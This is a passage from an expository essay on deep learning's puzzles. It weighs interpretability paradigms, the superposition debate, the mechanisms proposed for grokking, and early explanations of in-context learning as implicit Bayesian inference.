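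The blog post *mech interp lacks good paradigms* gives a good example of lacking the concept. An investigator is studying a quantity that goes up when a system gets warmer. It sometimes also goes up when two different gases mix, so the investigator concludes that it responds to two unrelated things. The description fits entropy, which measures roughly how many arrangements of the molecules would look the same from outside. Heating and mixing both increase that number. An investigator who knew the path of every molecule but had never thought of counting arrangements would still see two unrelated effects.

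The argument from known equations therefore rules out only new basic laws. Supporters of learning mechanics want a new theory at a higher level, as thermodynamics was for steam engines, and the argument does not rule that out.

This view also leaves out the data. Researchers can look at every training photograph, but nobody has an equation for the process that produces photographs, and a network's error on new ones depends on that process. The contrast therefore still fits in part, because an unnoticed regularity in language or images could explain a network's success, as an unnoticed planet explained the motion of Uranus.

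### Whether there is a theory to contradict

A field without a paradigm can have surprises but not anomalies as Kuhn defined them. If deep learning is such a field, there is little point in asking whether its puzzles resemble those of Uranus or Mercury.

This argument goes too far for generalization, because the textbook warnings about zero training error reflected a shared expectation that deep networks violated. It is more plausible for what happens inside a trained network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what the parts of a network compute, have argued about whether their field has a paradigm.

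*mech interp lacks good paradigms* takes the pessimistic side, citing Kuhn's view that research without a paradigm is mostly random fact-gathering. It also mentions a thought experiment in which neuroscientists apply their methods to a microprocessor. Engineers understand the chip completely, but disabling its parts one at a time and watching what goes wrong would reveal almost nothing about how it is organized. If the method fails on a chip, it may also mislead people who use it on a neural network.

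In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability has had a paradigm from the start, having inherited one from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older school that studied thinking with networks of simple units. The shared ideas include the claims that a network represents things and that one representation can be spread over many units. Interpretability researchers also look for the images that make a unit most active, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with brain cells in 1959. They switch off parts of a network, as neuroscientists disable parts of the brain by cooling or burning tissue. Researchers in both fields are also rewarded for the same kind of discovery, such as a brain cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston or an artificial one that responds to Donald Trump.

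Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two "waves". From about 2012 to 2021, researchers mostly looked for single units with recognizable functions. That wave ended in a crisis when many units seemed to have several unrelated functions. Since 2022, researchers have mostly looked for "features", patterns of activity across many units that stand for one concept. By 2025 he thought this approach was in crisis too. Nobody could define a feature satisfactorily, and features that looked basic split into smaller ones when researchers repeated the analysis and allowed for more features. His own group was trying to split up a network's weights instead of its activity, but he did not yet claim that this was a third wave.

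Some commenters on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* were unconvinced. One, with a background in neuroscience, pointed out that the borrowed ideas date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI were hardly separate, and that nearly every science uses the method of switching a part off to see what happens. Another said that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic only mean that it has no good paradigm. When Adam Shai asked what researchers should do differently depending on the answer, Sharkey replied that he wasn't sure it made much practical difference.

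Sharkey also concedes that the field may well be pre-paradigmatic if we regard it as a branch of machine learning. This means that the same observation can be an anomaly in one field and routine in another. Units with several unrelated functions caused a crisis among people studying artificial networks in the late 2010s, but neuroscientists had been reporting the same thing in brains since perhaps 1998, under the name "mixed selectivity". There is therefore no single answer for deep learning as a whole, and we have to ask for each puzzle who expected something else and why.

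### Puzzles that hardly occur in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that many of deep learning's famous puzzles are worth solving one at a time. They describe puzzles such as double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis as edge cases, meaning results that challenge people's intuitions but don't appear prominently in practical uses of deep learning. By June 2025, the three papers that introduced these puzzles had 7,272 citations in total, and 149 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2024, a leading conference, mentioned at least one of these puzzles by name.

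The lottery ticket hypothesis is the claim that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller network that would do just as well if trained alone. Experiments support this. If engineers could find the small network in advance, they could save a lot of computing. But the original method of finding it is to train the large network, remove the least important weights and return the others to their starting values, so it saves no computing. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis, has since said that he doesn't think researchers should be working on it.

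The other two examples have similar limits. Double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers measure how language models improve with size, perhaps because the usual precautions against overfitting remove it. Grokking had appeared mostly on small artificial datasets when Jeffares and van der Schaar wrote.

They still think edge cases are useful for testing broad explanatory theories, which are about learning in general, because an edge case can show that such a theory needs correcting. Edge cases are less useful for producing narrow ad hoc hypotheses, which explain one phenomenon after the event and have no consequences for anything else. Double descent, for example, showed that an old rule needed correcting. The rule was that once added complexity starts to raise a model's test error, adding more won't help. If the rule can fail, an engineer whose model has started to do worse has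 a reason to try a much larger one.

They invented a "unified theory" of double descent and grokking to show how easy it is to produce a narrow explanation. They took published examples of each, rounded the networks' weights and counted the primes. The count tracked test performance in both cases, although it was computed without the test labels. They then added a mock explanation, in which hidden arithmetic symmetries in the training data make gradient descent favor prime weights. An engineer who believed this might try to improve a network by controlling how many of its weights are prime, which they call a dead end.

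The parody works because it resembles real research. Countless statistics can be calculated from a network's weights, but a graph of double descent has only a few bends to match, so anyone who tries enough statistics will find one that fits. Hall's exponent had a similar weakness, but astronomers could test it on the Moon. Jeffares and van der Schaar want explanations in deep learning to be tested in the same way, by whether they predict something outside the setting they came from.

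Their other recommendations are practical:

- Find out exactly when a phenomenon occurs, with which data, network designs and training methods, and share the code so that others don't have to rediscover it.
- Decide early what broader question the phenomenon could help to answer.
- Compare rival explanations with each other, which researchers rarely do.
- Register predictions before running an experiment, publish negative results and repeat other people's studies.

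They answer three objections. The first is that some research is done purely out of curiosity. They reply that most people in this field want their work to be useful eventually, and cite a study of machine learning papers in which 96 percent appealed to performance as a value. The second is that researchers already know that edge cases matter for their broader lessons. They accept that some do, but say that many papers still explain a single phenomenon without connecting it to anything else. The third is that nobody can tell in advance which theories will be useful. They answer that such guesses are unreliable but better than chance, and that research funding depends on making them.

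Mercury is a difficult case for that last answer. The 43 arcseconds had no practical importance, and an astronomer in 1880 who chose problems by their likely usefulness would have had good reason to ignore them. But they were an excellent test of a general theory of gravity, and Einstein used them as one, which Jeffares and van der Schaar would approve of. So we can infer little about whether a puzzle needs a new theory from how rarely it matters in practice.

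Researchers create many of these effects themselves, which is a better reason for caution. Astronomers did nothing to make Mercury's orbit turn, but a researcher has to choose a small dataset and suitable settings to make a network grok. The cause is easier to find because the researcher can change one setting at a time. But because the conditions were chosen to produce the effect, it is harder to know whether the same cause matters in ordinary networks.

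### Neurons that seemed to mix concepts

A recent dispute in interpretability shows how hard it can be to tell whether an anomaly exists. It concerns neurons, the simple units in a network's layers. Researchers had hoped to understand a network by learning what each neuron responds to, but many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to things that seem unrelated. For example, one neuron in Inception v1, an image network, responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023).

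The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Two numbers, for example, can store three concepts if each concept has its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

> A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, the network multiplies the stored numbers by that concept's numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero:

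> only A present: stored numbers (1, 0) → A = 1, B = 0, C = 0
>
> A and B both present: stored numbers (0.5, 0.87) → A = 0.5, B = 0.5, C = 0

This works perfectly when only one concept is present and less well when two are, so it suits concepts that rarely occur together. But neither number then has a single meaning. If networks do this on a large scale, examining neurons one at a time is nearly hopeless. Many researchers therefore began training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that network instead of individual neurons.

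In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the original evidence, which he had helped to produce. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car signal in Inception v1 that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, as though the network were storing it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it and that he knows of no other published example. The cat-and-car neuron may also have a simple explanation. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review, he found that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

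He also retrained Inception v1 with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, almost none of the original network's neurons had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent of the improved network's were. He estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In 2023, researchers on a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of the neurons in a language model, even by the project's most generous measure.

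Cammarata thinks most of the apparent mixing comes from how neurons develop during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the two were unrelated.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron active, whereas Shone and Dunlap also asked what it adds to the model's output. They found a neuron that is active for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely for both. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time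 in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions, so this figure doesn't mean that 99 percent of neurons add only one concept.

Two other papers offer similar evidence. Nine months before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*) found that neurons divide up a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which removes one reason for preferring the autoencoders. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*) wrote short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model and used them to simulate the neurons' strong activity. The simulations undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from switching a neuron off. The researchers also found that some neurons really are polysemantic.

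This dispute fits the contrast better than the three arguments suggest. Superposition was proposed as a second principle of learning, which took over when a network ran out of neurons for grouping related things together. Cammarata says that the ordinary principle of grouping was enough, and that the anomaly came from flaws in the network's design and in researchers' tools. If he is right, researchers adopted a new theory to explain an anomaly that was largely a fault in the observations, and the older view can account for it.

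Some researchers disagree. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

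Even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neurons they studied, for each word or piece of a word, raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed to keep the rise in loss to that level. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Understanding every neuron, like knowing the exact equations, would still leave people to explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons work together to produce one piece of a word.

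Superposition may also still occur in the residual stream, a running list of numbers to which each layer of a language model adds its results and which later layers read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream because saving space matters much more there. She doesn't expect it in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would make the concepts interfere too much with each other.

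The size of this anomaly also depends on what counts as one concept, which researchers have not agreed on. A neuron that responds to closely related idioms in two languages could be counted as representing one concept or two. Cammarata's percentages change with such choices and with how much weak activity he counts, so he presents them as a rough guide and is more interested in why things share a neuron. By contrast, astronomers who disagreed about the cause of Mercury's anomalous motion agreed on its size to within a few arcseconds.

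## Grokking: what was found and what kind of explanation it received

Researchers disagree about how many neurons mix unrelated concepts, but nobody doubts that grokking happens. It can be reproduced on a single graphics processor, and the delay in generalization is easy to see on a graph. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues described experiments they had done at OpenAI and first presented at a workshop in 2021.

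### A table with half its entries missing

They trained a network on part of an arithmetic table and tested it on the missing entries. Their best-known example is division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the numbers from 0 to 96 and starts again at 0 after 96, as a clock starts again after 12. Dividing *x* by *y* means finding the number that gives *x* when multiplied by *y*. Since *y* can't be 0, the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

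The network was a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 weights, or more than 80 for every training example. It got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. It did hardly better than chance on the missing entries until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right.

This contradicted the experience of people who train networks. They were used to only small gains after the loss on unseen data stopped falling, and they expected a network to change little once its training loss was low and steady. Many use early stopping, which ends training when results on unseen data stop improving. In this run, the loss on the missing entries rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling again, so early stopping would have ended the run far too soon.

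No established theory had ruled this out, however. The generalization guarantees that Wilson defends limit a trained network's error, but they contain no term for training time. Grokking is therefore an anomaly only in the weak sense that it broke an expectation many people shared but nobody had derived from a theory.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. Power and colleagues found that with plenty of data, results on seen and unseen entries improved together. When they trained networks on 25 to 30 percent of a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data raised the typical time to success on unseen entries by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, removing five points makes the wait five to eight times as long. For some operations, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the network only memorized, even with 95 percent of the table.

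Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, helped more than anything else the researchers tried. It more than halved the data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives. But they left it out of the million-step run to show how late success can come.

### The rule inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a one-layer network's weights to work out how it adds numbers modulo 113. They had trained it with weight decay on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

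The network places the numbers around a circle and turns addition into rotation. If neighboring numbers are an angle *w* apart, the number *a* lies at the angle *wa*, and the network stores its cosine and sine. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the position of the sum:

> cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
>
> sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A similar identity lets the network give every possible answer *c* a score:

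> score of c = cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

Addition modulo 5 is small enough to do by hand. The five numbers are 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°:

> 3: cos 216° = −0.81, sin 216° = −0.59
>
> 4: cos 288° = 0.31, sin 288° = −0.95
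>
> cosine for the sum = (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81
>
> sine for the sum = (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) = −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59

These belong to the angle 144°, which is the position of 2. The scores agree:

| Possible answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The highest score goes to 2, and 3 + 4 = 7 is indeed 2 modulo 5.

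With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbors are 3.2° apart, and the best wrong answers score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network widens this gap by using five circles, on which each number lies 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places farther around than the number before it. The wrong answers that score best on the first circle, those 8 away from the right answer, score −0.99 on the second. Only the right answer scores 1 on all five circles, so it has the highest total.

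Nanda and colleagues checked this and found that a sum of five such cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network clearly worse, while removing everything except those five frequencies reduced its loss by 70 percent.

### Progress that the test results hid

Once they knew what the finished network used, they could look for it in earlier versions. They made two measurements. In one, they kept only the five frequencies in the output, to see how well the unfinished rule worked by itself. In the other, they removed those frequencies and tested the network on its training examples, to see how well it could do by memorizing. Training fell into three phases:

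- Up to about pass 1,400 through the data, the network memorized its training examples and did not use the five frequencies.
- From 1,400 to 9,400, the rule formed. The training and test losses hardly moved. But without the five frequencies, the network did worse and worse on its training examples, so it was relying on them more and more.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the weights that stored the memorized answers shrank, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

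The network had built the rule before the test results showed it, and the jump came when the memorized answers stopped interfering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls grokking the controlled setting in which researchers have most completely demonstrated measurements of a network's progress. However, they had to understand the finished network before they could make these measurements. Nanda and colleagues say they have no way to predict when the jump will come.

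### Why the rule replaces the memorized answers

It is still puzzling that training replaces a method that already gets every training example right. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) had linked generalization to the network arranging its internal representations in a structure that suits the task. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) pointed instead to the overall size of the weights. They argued that training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only within a certain range of sizes. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly, but it generalizes only after the weights shrink into that range. By controlling the initial size, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks.

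The explanation that led to the most surprising predictions came from Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. With weight decay, training reduces this total:

> loss on the training examples + strength of weight decay × (sum of the squared weights) ÷ 2

After the network gets every training example right, it can still lower the first term by becoming more confident. This usually takes larger weights, which raise the second term. A method is more "efficient" if it reaches the same confidence with smaller weights. Memorizing needs larger weights for each additional example, while a rule that already covers the new example does not.

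Suppose memorizing needs 1 unit of weight for every 100 examples and the rule always needs 16. With 1,000 examples, memorizing needs less weight than the rule (10 units), and with 3,000 it needs more (30 units). The two are equal at 1,600 examples, the critical size. Above it, the network memorizes first because that is quicker to learn, then gradually moves to the rule, which needs less weight.

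Varma and colleagues worked out what should happen below and near the critical size, and found two effects that nobody had reported:

- Ungrokking: a network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on too small a part of the table. In the experiments, accuracy on unseen entries fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero within a narrow range of sizes. As they had predicted, the strength of the weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy.
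- Semi-grokking: near the critical size, the network might settle on a mixture of memorizing and the rule. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly ended this way. In one example, the network reached 83 percent accuracy on unseen entries.

Ungrokking is stronger evidence for the theory than semi-grokking. In ordinary forgetting, new examples displace what a network learned from old ones, but here the researchers only removed examples. The theory allowed semi-grokking but did not require it, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the half-successful networks would have learned the rule completely with more training.

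The explanation's main weakness is that it depends on weight decay, which Power and colleagues did not use in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues admit that their account is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent also favors efficient methods, though more weakly. That may be true, but they added the suggestion to cover a known exception and did not test it.

### From fixed features to learned ones

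Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a small network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked even though the overall size of its weights increased, so shrinking weights cannot explain this case.

Their explanation uses an idea from the theory of very wide networks. While the weights have barely moved from their starting values, a network behaves almost like a linear model:

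> output ≈ starting output + sum over all weights of (change in the weight × its initial effect on the output)

In what theorists call "lazy" training, the network fits the training examples using the features it started with, which on many tasks are of little use for new examples. If training continues, the weights may move far enough to change the features, and test results then improve.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on a task where the right output is the square of a hidden combination of the inputs. Leaving out constants, a lazy network with *D* inputs needs about *D*² examples to learn the task, while a network that changes its features needs only about *D*. With 100 inputs, they would expect grokking between 100 and 10,000 examples. With fewer examples the network can't find the pattern, and with more the lazy solution already works.

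They could also control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a fixed number. Larger multipliers lengthened the delay and small ones removed it. With a multiplier of 1,000, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the training examples, so the features stay almost fixed for longer. The method worked on the kind of transformer Nanda and colleagues had studied. It also removed the delay in an example from *Omnigrok*, a network that classifies handwritten digits, without changing the initial weights. Large initial weights also make a network lazy, which would explain why Liu and colleagues had found that they matter.

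More recent measurements suggest that "lazy" is too strong a word for the early stage. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, examined a network's features separately from the final layer, which turns them into answers. On three standard grokking tasks, the features were improving slowly before the jump. The final layer learned faster and fitted the training examples before the features were good enough for new ones. They also concluded that the handwritten-digit example was not genuine grokking, because its unusual training settings had caused the apparent delay by making the features worse early on.

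### Errors in the arithmetic

Many networks grok with weight decay but never without it. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced this partly to rounding errors. The networks in these experiments give each possible answer a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If there are only two possible answers and the right one leads by *m*, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^−m):

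> lead of 2: ln(1 + 0.135) = 0.127
>
> lead of 4: ln(1 + 0.018) = 0.018
>
> lead of 20: ln(1 + 0.000000002) = 0.000000002, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to 0

Doubling the scores turns a lead of 2 into a lead of 4, which changes no answers but lowers the loss a great deal. Prieto and colleagues found that once a network gets all its training examples right, much of each training step goes into scaling up the scores in this way, which delays learning the rule. If the scores grow far enough, the calculated loss becomes exactly zero, and so does the part of the update that strengthens the right answer. Training can then stop before the network has learned anything that works on new examples.

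Prieto and colleagues tested this by replacing the exponentials in softmax with a function that grows more slowly. Networks that had been stuck at chance then grokked without weight decay, although their weights became much larger. In another experiment, they removed the part of each step that only scales the weights up or down. The networks then learned the rule without first overfitting, and one got all the unseen entries right within 400 steps. Weight decay would work for a similar reason, since it pulls the weights back along the same direction. Their explanation does not fully account for why the improvement is so sudden, which they leave to later work.

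Some failures to grok were therefore literally errors of calculation, because the computer was not doing exactly what the equations specified. Rounding also affects an early explanation of grokking, the 2022 proposal by Thilak and colleagues that sudden spikes in the loss, which they called slingshots, could cause grokking without weight decay. According to *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026), the spikes disappear when the computer calculates the loss with 64-bit numbers.

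### One explanation for grokking and double descent

In the original experiment, the loss on the missing entries rose and then fell again, which is double descent over training time. Several groups have therefore looked for a common cause of grokking and double descent.

*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, 2023) proposes that networks learn different patterns at different speeds. If the patterns a network learns quickly are somewhat useful on new data, its test results improve early, get worse as it overfits, and improve again when it learns better patterns. If the quickly learned patterns are useless on new data, test results don't improve early, and the result looks like grokking.

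de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, compared the timing. They trained transformers without weight decay on two arithmetic tables. On one of them, the training error vanished at about step 5,000, but the network generalized only at about step 100,000. They also estimated how much information the network's inner layers kept about the input. This rose at first and began to fall at about the time the test error started its second descent. They concluded that a network first fits the data and then slowly discards unnecessary detail. It is no surprise that test accuracy improved when test error fell, since both measure the same answers. The agreement with the information estimate means more, but it comes from only two tasks.

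A shared explanation of grokking and double descent would also face the problems with double descent. Kubo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that there was no consensus on its mechanism when the training data contain wrong labels. Chou and colleagues attributed their example of double descent to non-standard training settings, as they had for the handwritten digits.

### The evidence from language models

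Large language models usually see most of their training text only about once, so they don't train for long on examples they have already memorized. Jeffares and van der Schaar described grokking as an edge case and reported that attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten saved stages in the training of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They grouped the training texts by when the model's loss on them settled, and paired each group with similar questions from standard tests. The model's answers to those questions improved well after its loss on the matching texts had settled, with longer delays for harder material. The researchers reported this as "local" grokking. They did not find the original pattern, in which a network first memorizes most of its training data and then improves on most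 test questions at once.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Li and colleagues also sorted the test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly, so each group was bound to show a rise at about that time. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, add that the saved models received extra training before each test, so the improvement may not come from the main training alone.

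Muckatira and colleagues trained much smaller models, with 35 to 130 million weights, and tested their grammar without extra training. Each test was a pair of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and a model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. The researchers separated the pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from the rest. For five kinds of grammar, the models reached 80 percent accuracy sooner on the first group than on the second. When the researchers instead divided the pairs at random, 1,000 times, they rarely found such a large lag. A sixth kind of grammar showed no lag, and the researchers left it out of the main analysis.

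This is much milder than the original effect. The runs lasted 2,000 steps and the first test came at step 100, so the unseen phrases could take at most 20 times as long as the seen ones, compared with about 1,000 times as long in the division experiment. Accuracy of 80 percent on familiar phrases is also well short of perfect memorization. Both groups found a delay between learning some of the text and handling related new cases, but neither has shown a whole language model fitting its data perfectly and then suddenly generalizing much later.

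### What kind of explanation this is

Nanda and colleagues gave their account of the mechanism in January 2023, less than two years after the workshop in 2021, which seems quick even compared with Neptune. Their account explains what the network learned and what happened before the jump, but not the length of the delay. In March 2026, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still described that length as an unresolved question and proposed a law for it. By October, *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) had again raised the question of what determines the delay. By that measure, grokking had gone without a full explanation for more than five years.

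None of the main explanations changes the rules of training, and each relies on ideas that people already had.

| Explanation | Question it answers | Existing idea it uses | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | What does the network learn? | Trigonometric identities | Measures of hidden progress |
| Varma and colleagues | Why does the rule replace memorizing? | Weight decay | Ungrokking and semi-grokking |
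| Kumar and colleagues | Why does the rule come late? | Lazy training in wide networks | A multiplier that lengthens or removes the delay |
| Prieto and colleagues | Why is weight decay so often necessary? | Rounding errors | Grokking without weight decay, and learning without the delay |

Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, and also produced it in arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant information to the inputs. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that it can happen in ridge regression, a classical method that fits a linear model and penalizes large weights. If such a simple model can grok, explaining the effect does not require new laws of deep learning.

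The mistaken auxiliary assumption was that a network with no training errors has nearly finished learning. Gradient descent reduces the loss, and it can keep changing the weights long after the network stops making training errors. Grokking resembles the anomaly of Uranus in this respect, because astronomers had also wrongly assumed that they knew all the planets. The explanation of grokking passes Lakatos's test too, because Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking before anyone had seen it.

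The explanations only partly combine into one. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) connects two of them mathematically for training with weight decay. The network first moves quickly to the lazy solution, then slowly toward one that fits the data with smaller weights. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* studies several mechanisms in one simple model, including grokking without weight decay. In that model, the starting weights, the strength of the pattern, the regularization and the amount of data together determine whether and when grokking occurs.

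According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), it is unclear whether changes in the size of the weights cause delayed generalization or only accompany it. Researchers also dispute whether grokking is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, like water freezing, or a smooth change that only looks abrupt. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) proposes to settle this by varying the size of the system and checking whether the results rule out a smooth change. There is even some doubt about which rules networks learn. For tables of rearrangements, Chughtai and colleagues proposed one rule in 2023, and Stander and colleagues proposed a different one in 2024.

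Nobody has yet calculated, from the settings of the original grokking experiment, why the network needed close to a million steps and how much of that delay each cause explains. Astronomers could make this kind of calculation for the Moon's acceleration, working out how much of it Laplace's explanation covered and how much it left unexplained.

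## In-context learning: what was found and what kind of explanation it received

Unlike grokking, which changes a network's weights late in training, in-context learning happens after training, when the weights no longer change. Brown, Mann and colleagues made it widely known in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights.

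In one test, GPT-3 had to restore words with a random space or punctuation mark between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" for "succession". With an instruction but no examples, it restored 8.26 percent of 10,000 words. Changing only the prompt raised this to 45.4 percent with one example and 67.2 percent with 100 examples.

Examples didn't always help. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 got 76.2 percent right with no examples, 72.5 percent with one and 86.4 percent with several. The format that helped GPT-3 lowered the accuracy of the smallest model in the study by almost 20 percent. Even with 100 examples, GPT-3 could hardly ever restore a word whose letters had been reversed.

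Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognized tasks it had already learned in training. They thought the answer probably varied by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, but it probably learned artificial tasks, like unscrambling words, from the examples in the prompt.

### Which expectation it broke

Learning doesn't have to mean changing the weights, although people who train networks usually think of it that way. A spreadsheet function that fits a trend line learns from whatever data someone gives it, while its code stays the same. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) likewise notes that least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, qualifies as an in-context learner. A transformer differs in that its learning method was produced by training rather than written by a programmer.

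The guarantees of generalization theory cover new examples from the same source as the training data. A prompt of one scrambled word after another is very unlike ordinary web text, so the theory gives no reason to expect either success or failure on it.

Brown and colleagues weren't completely surprised to find in-context learning. An earlier model, GPT-2, had shown a weak form of it, and they had reasoned that it might improve as models got larger. Researchers had also been trying since the 1980s to build networks that learn how to learn. In-context learning is therefore an anomaly only in the weak sense that grokking is, and there is less reason to call it one. But it is clearly unusual, and even Wilson counts it among the distinctive features of deep learning.

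### Inferring which task the examples come from

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that most documents are coherent. A short biography, for example, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that predicts such text well has to infer what kind of document it is processing, and it can use the same ability on a prompt. If the prompt describes Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish".

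Xie and colleagues call the hidden kind of document a concept. A Bayesian model considers every concept and weights each one by how well it fits the prompt:

> probability of an answer = sum over concepts of (probability of the answer under that concept × probability of the concept given the prompt)

Suppose there are only two concepts, and the model starts out 10 percent sure that the text is about nationalities and 90 percent sure that it is about occupations. Suppose also that each example is ten times as likely under the nationality concept:

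> no examples: odds of 1 to 9 → 10% sure of nationality
>
> one example: 10 to 9 → 53%
>
> two examples: 100 to 9 → 92%
>
> three examples: 1,000 to 9 → 99%

However, a prompt is an odd document because real biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and the jump itself could count as evidence for the wrong concept. If each jump favored occupations by 4 to 1, an example would still multiply the odds by 2.5, and the model would identify the right concept more slowly. If each jump favored occupations by 20 to 1, more examples would make the model worse. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the predictions become as accurate as possible if each example gives more information about the concept than the odd format takes away.

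The proof assumes that the model has learned the probabilities of its training text perfectly, that a simple kind of random process generated that text, and that the task in the prompt is one of the concepts behind the text. Under these assumptions, the model selects a task it learned in training. The theory does not explain how a network would carry out the calculation.

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tested its theory on a small artificial dataset with hidden concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and the length of each one, as the theory had suggested. Both transformers and LSTMs learned from prompts. LSTMs are an older type of network that doesn't rely on attention, the operation at the center of a transformer, so an explanation that depends on attention can't cover every case. Larger models learned better from prompts than smaller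 ones with the same training loss. The theory can't account for this, because it deals only with the training text, not the network.

### A training step inside one layer

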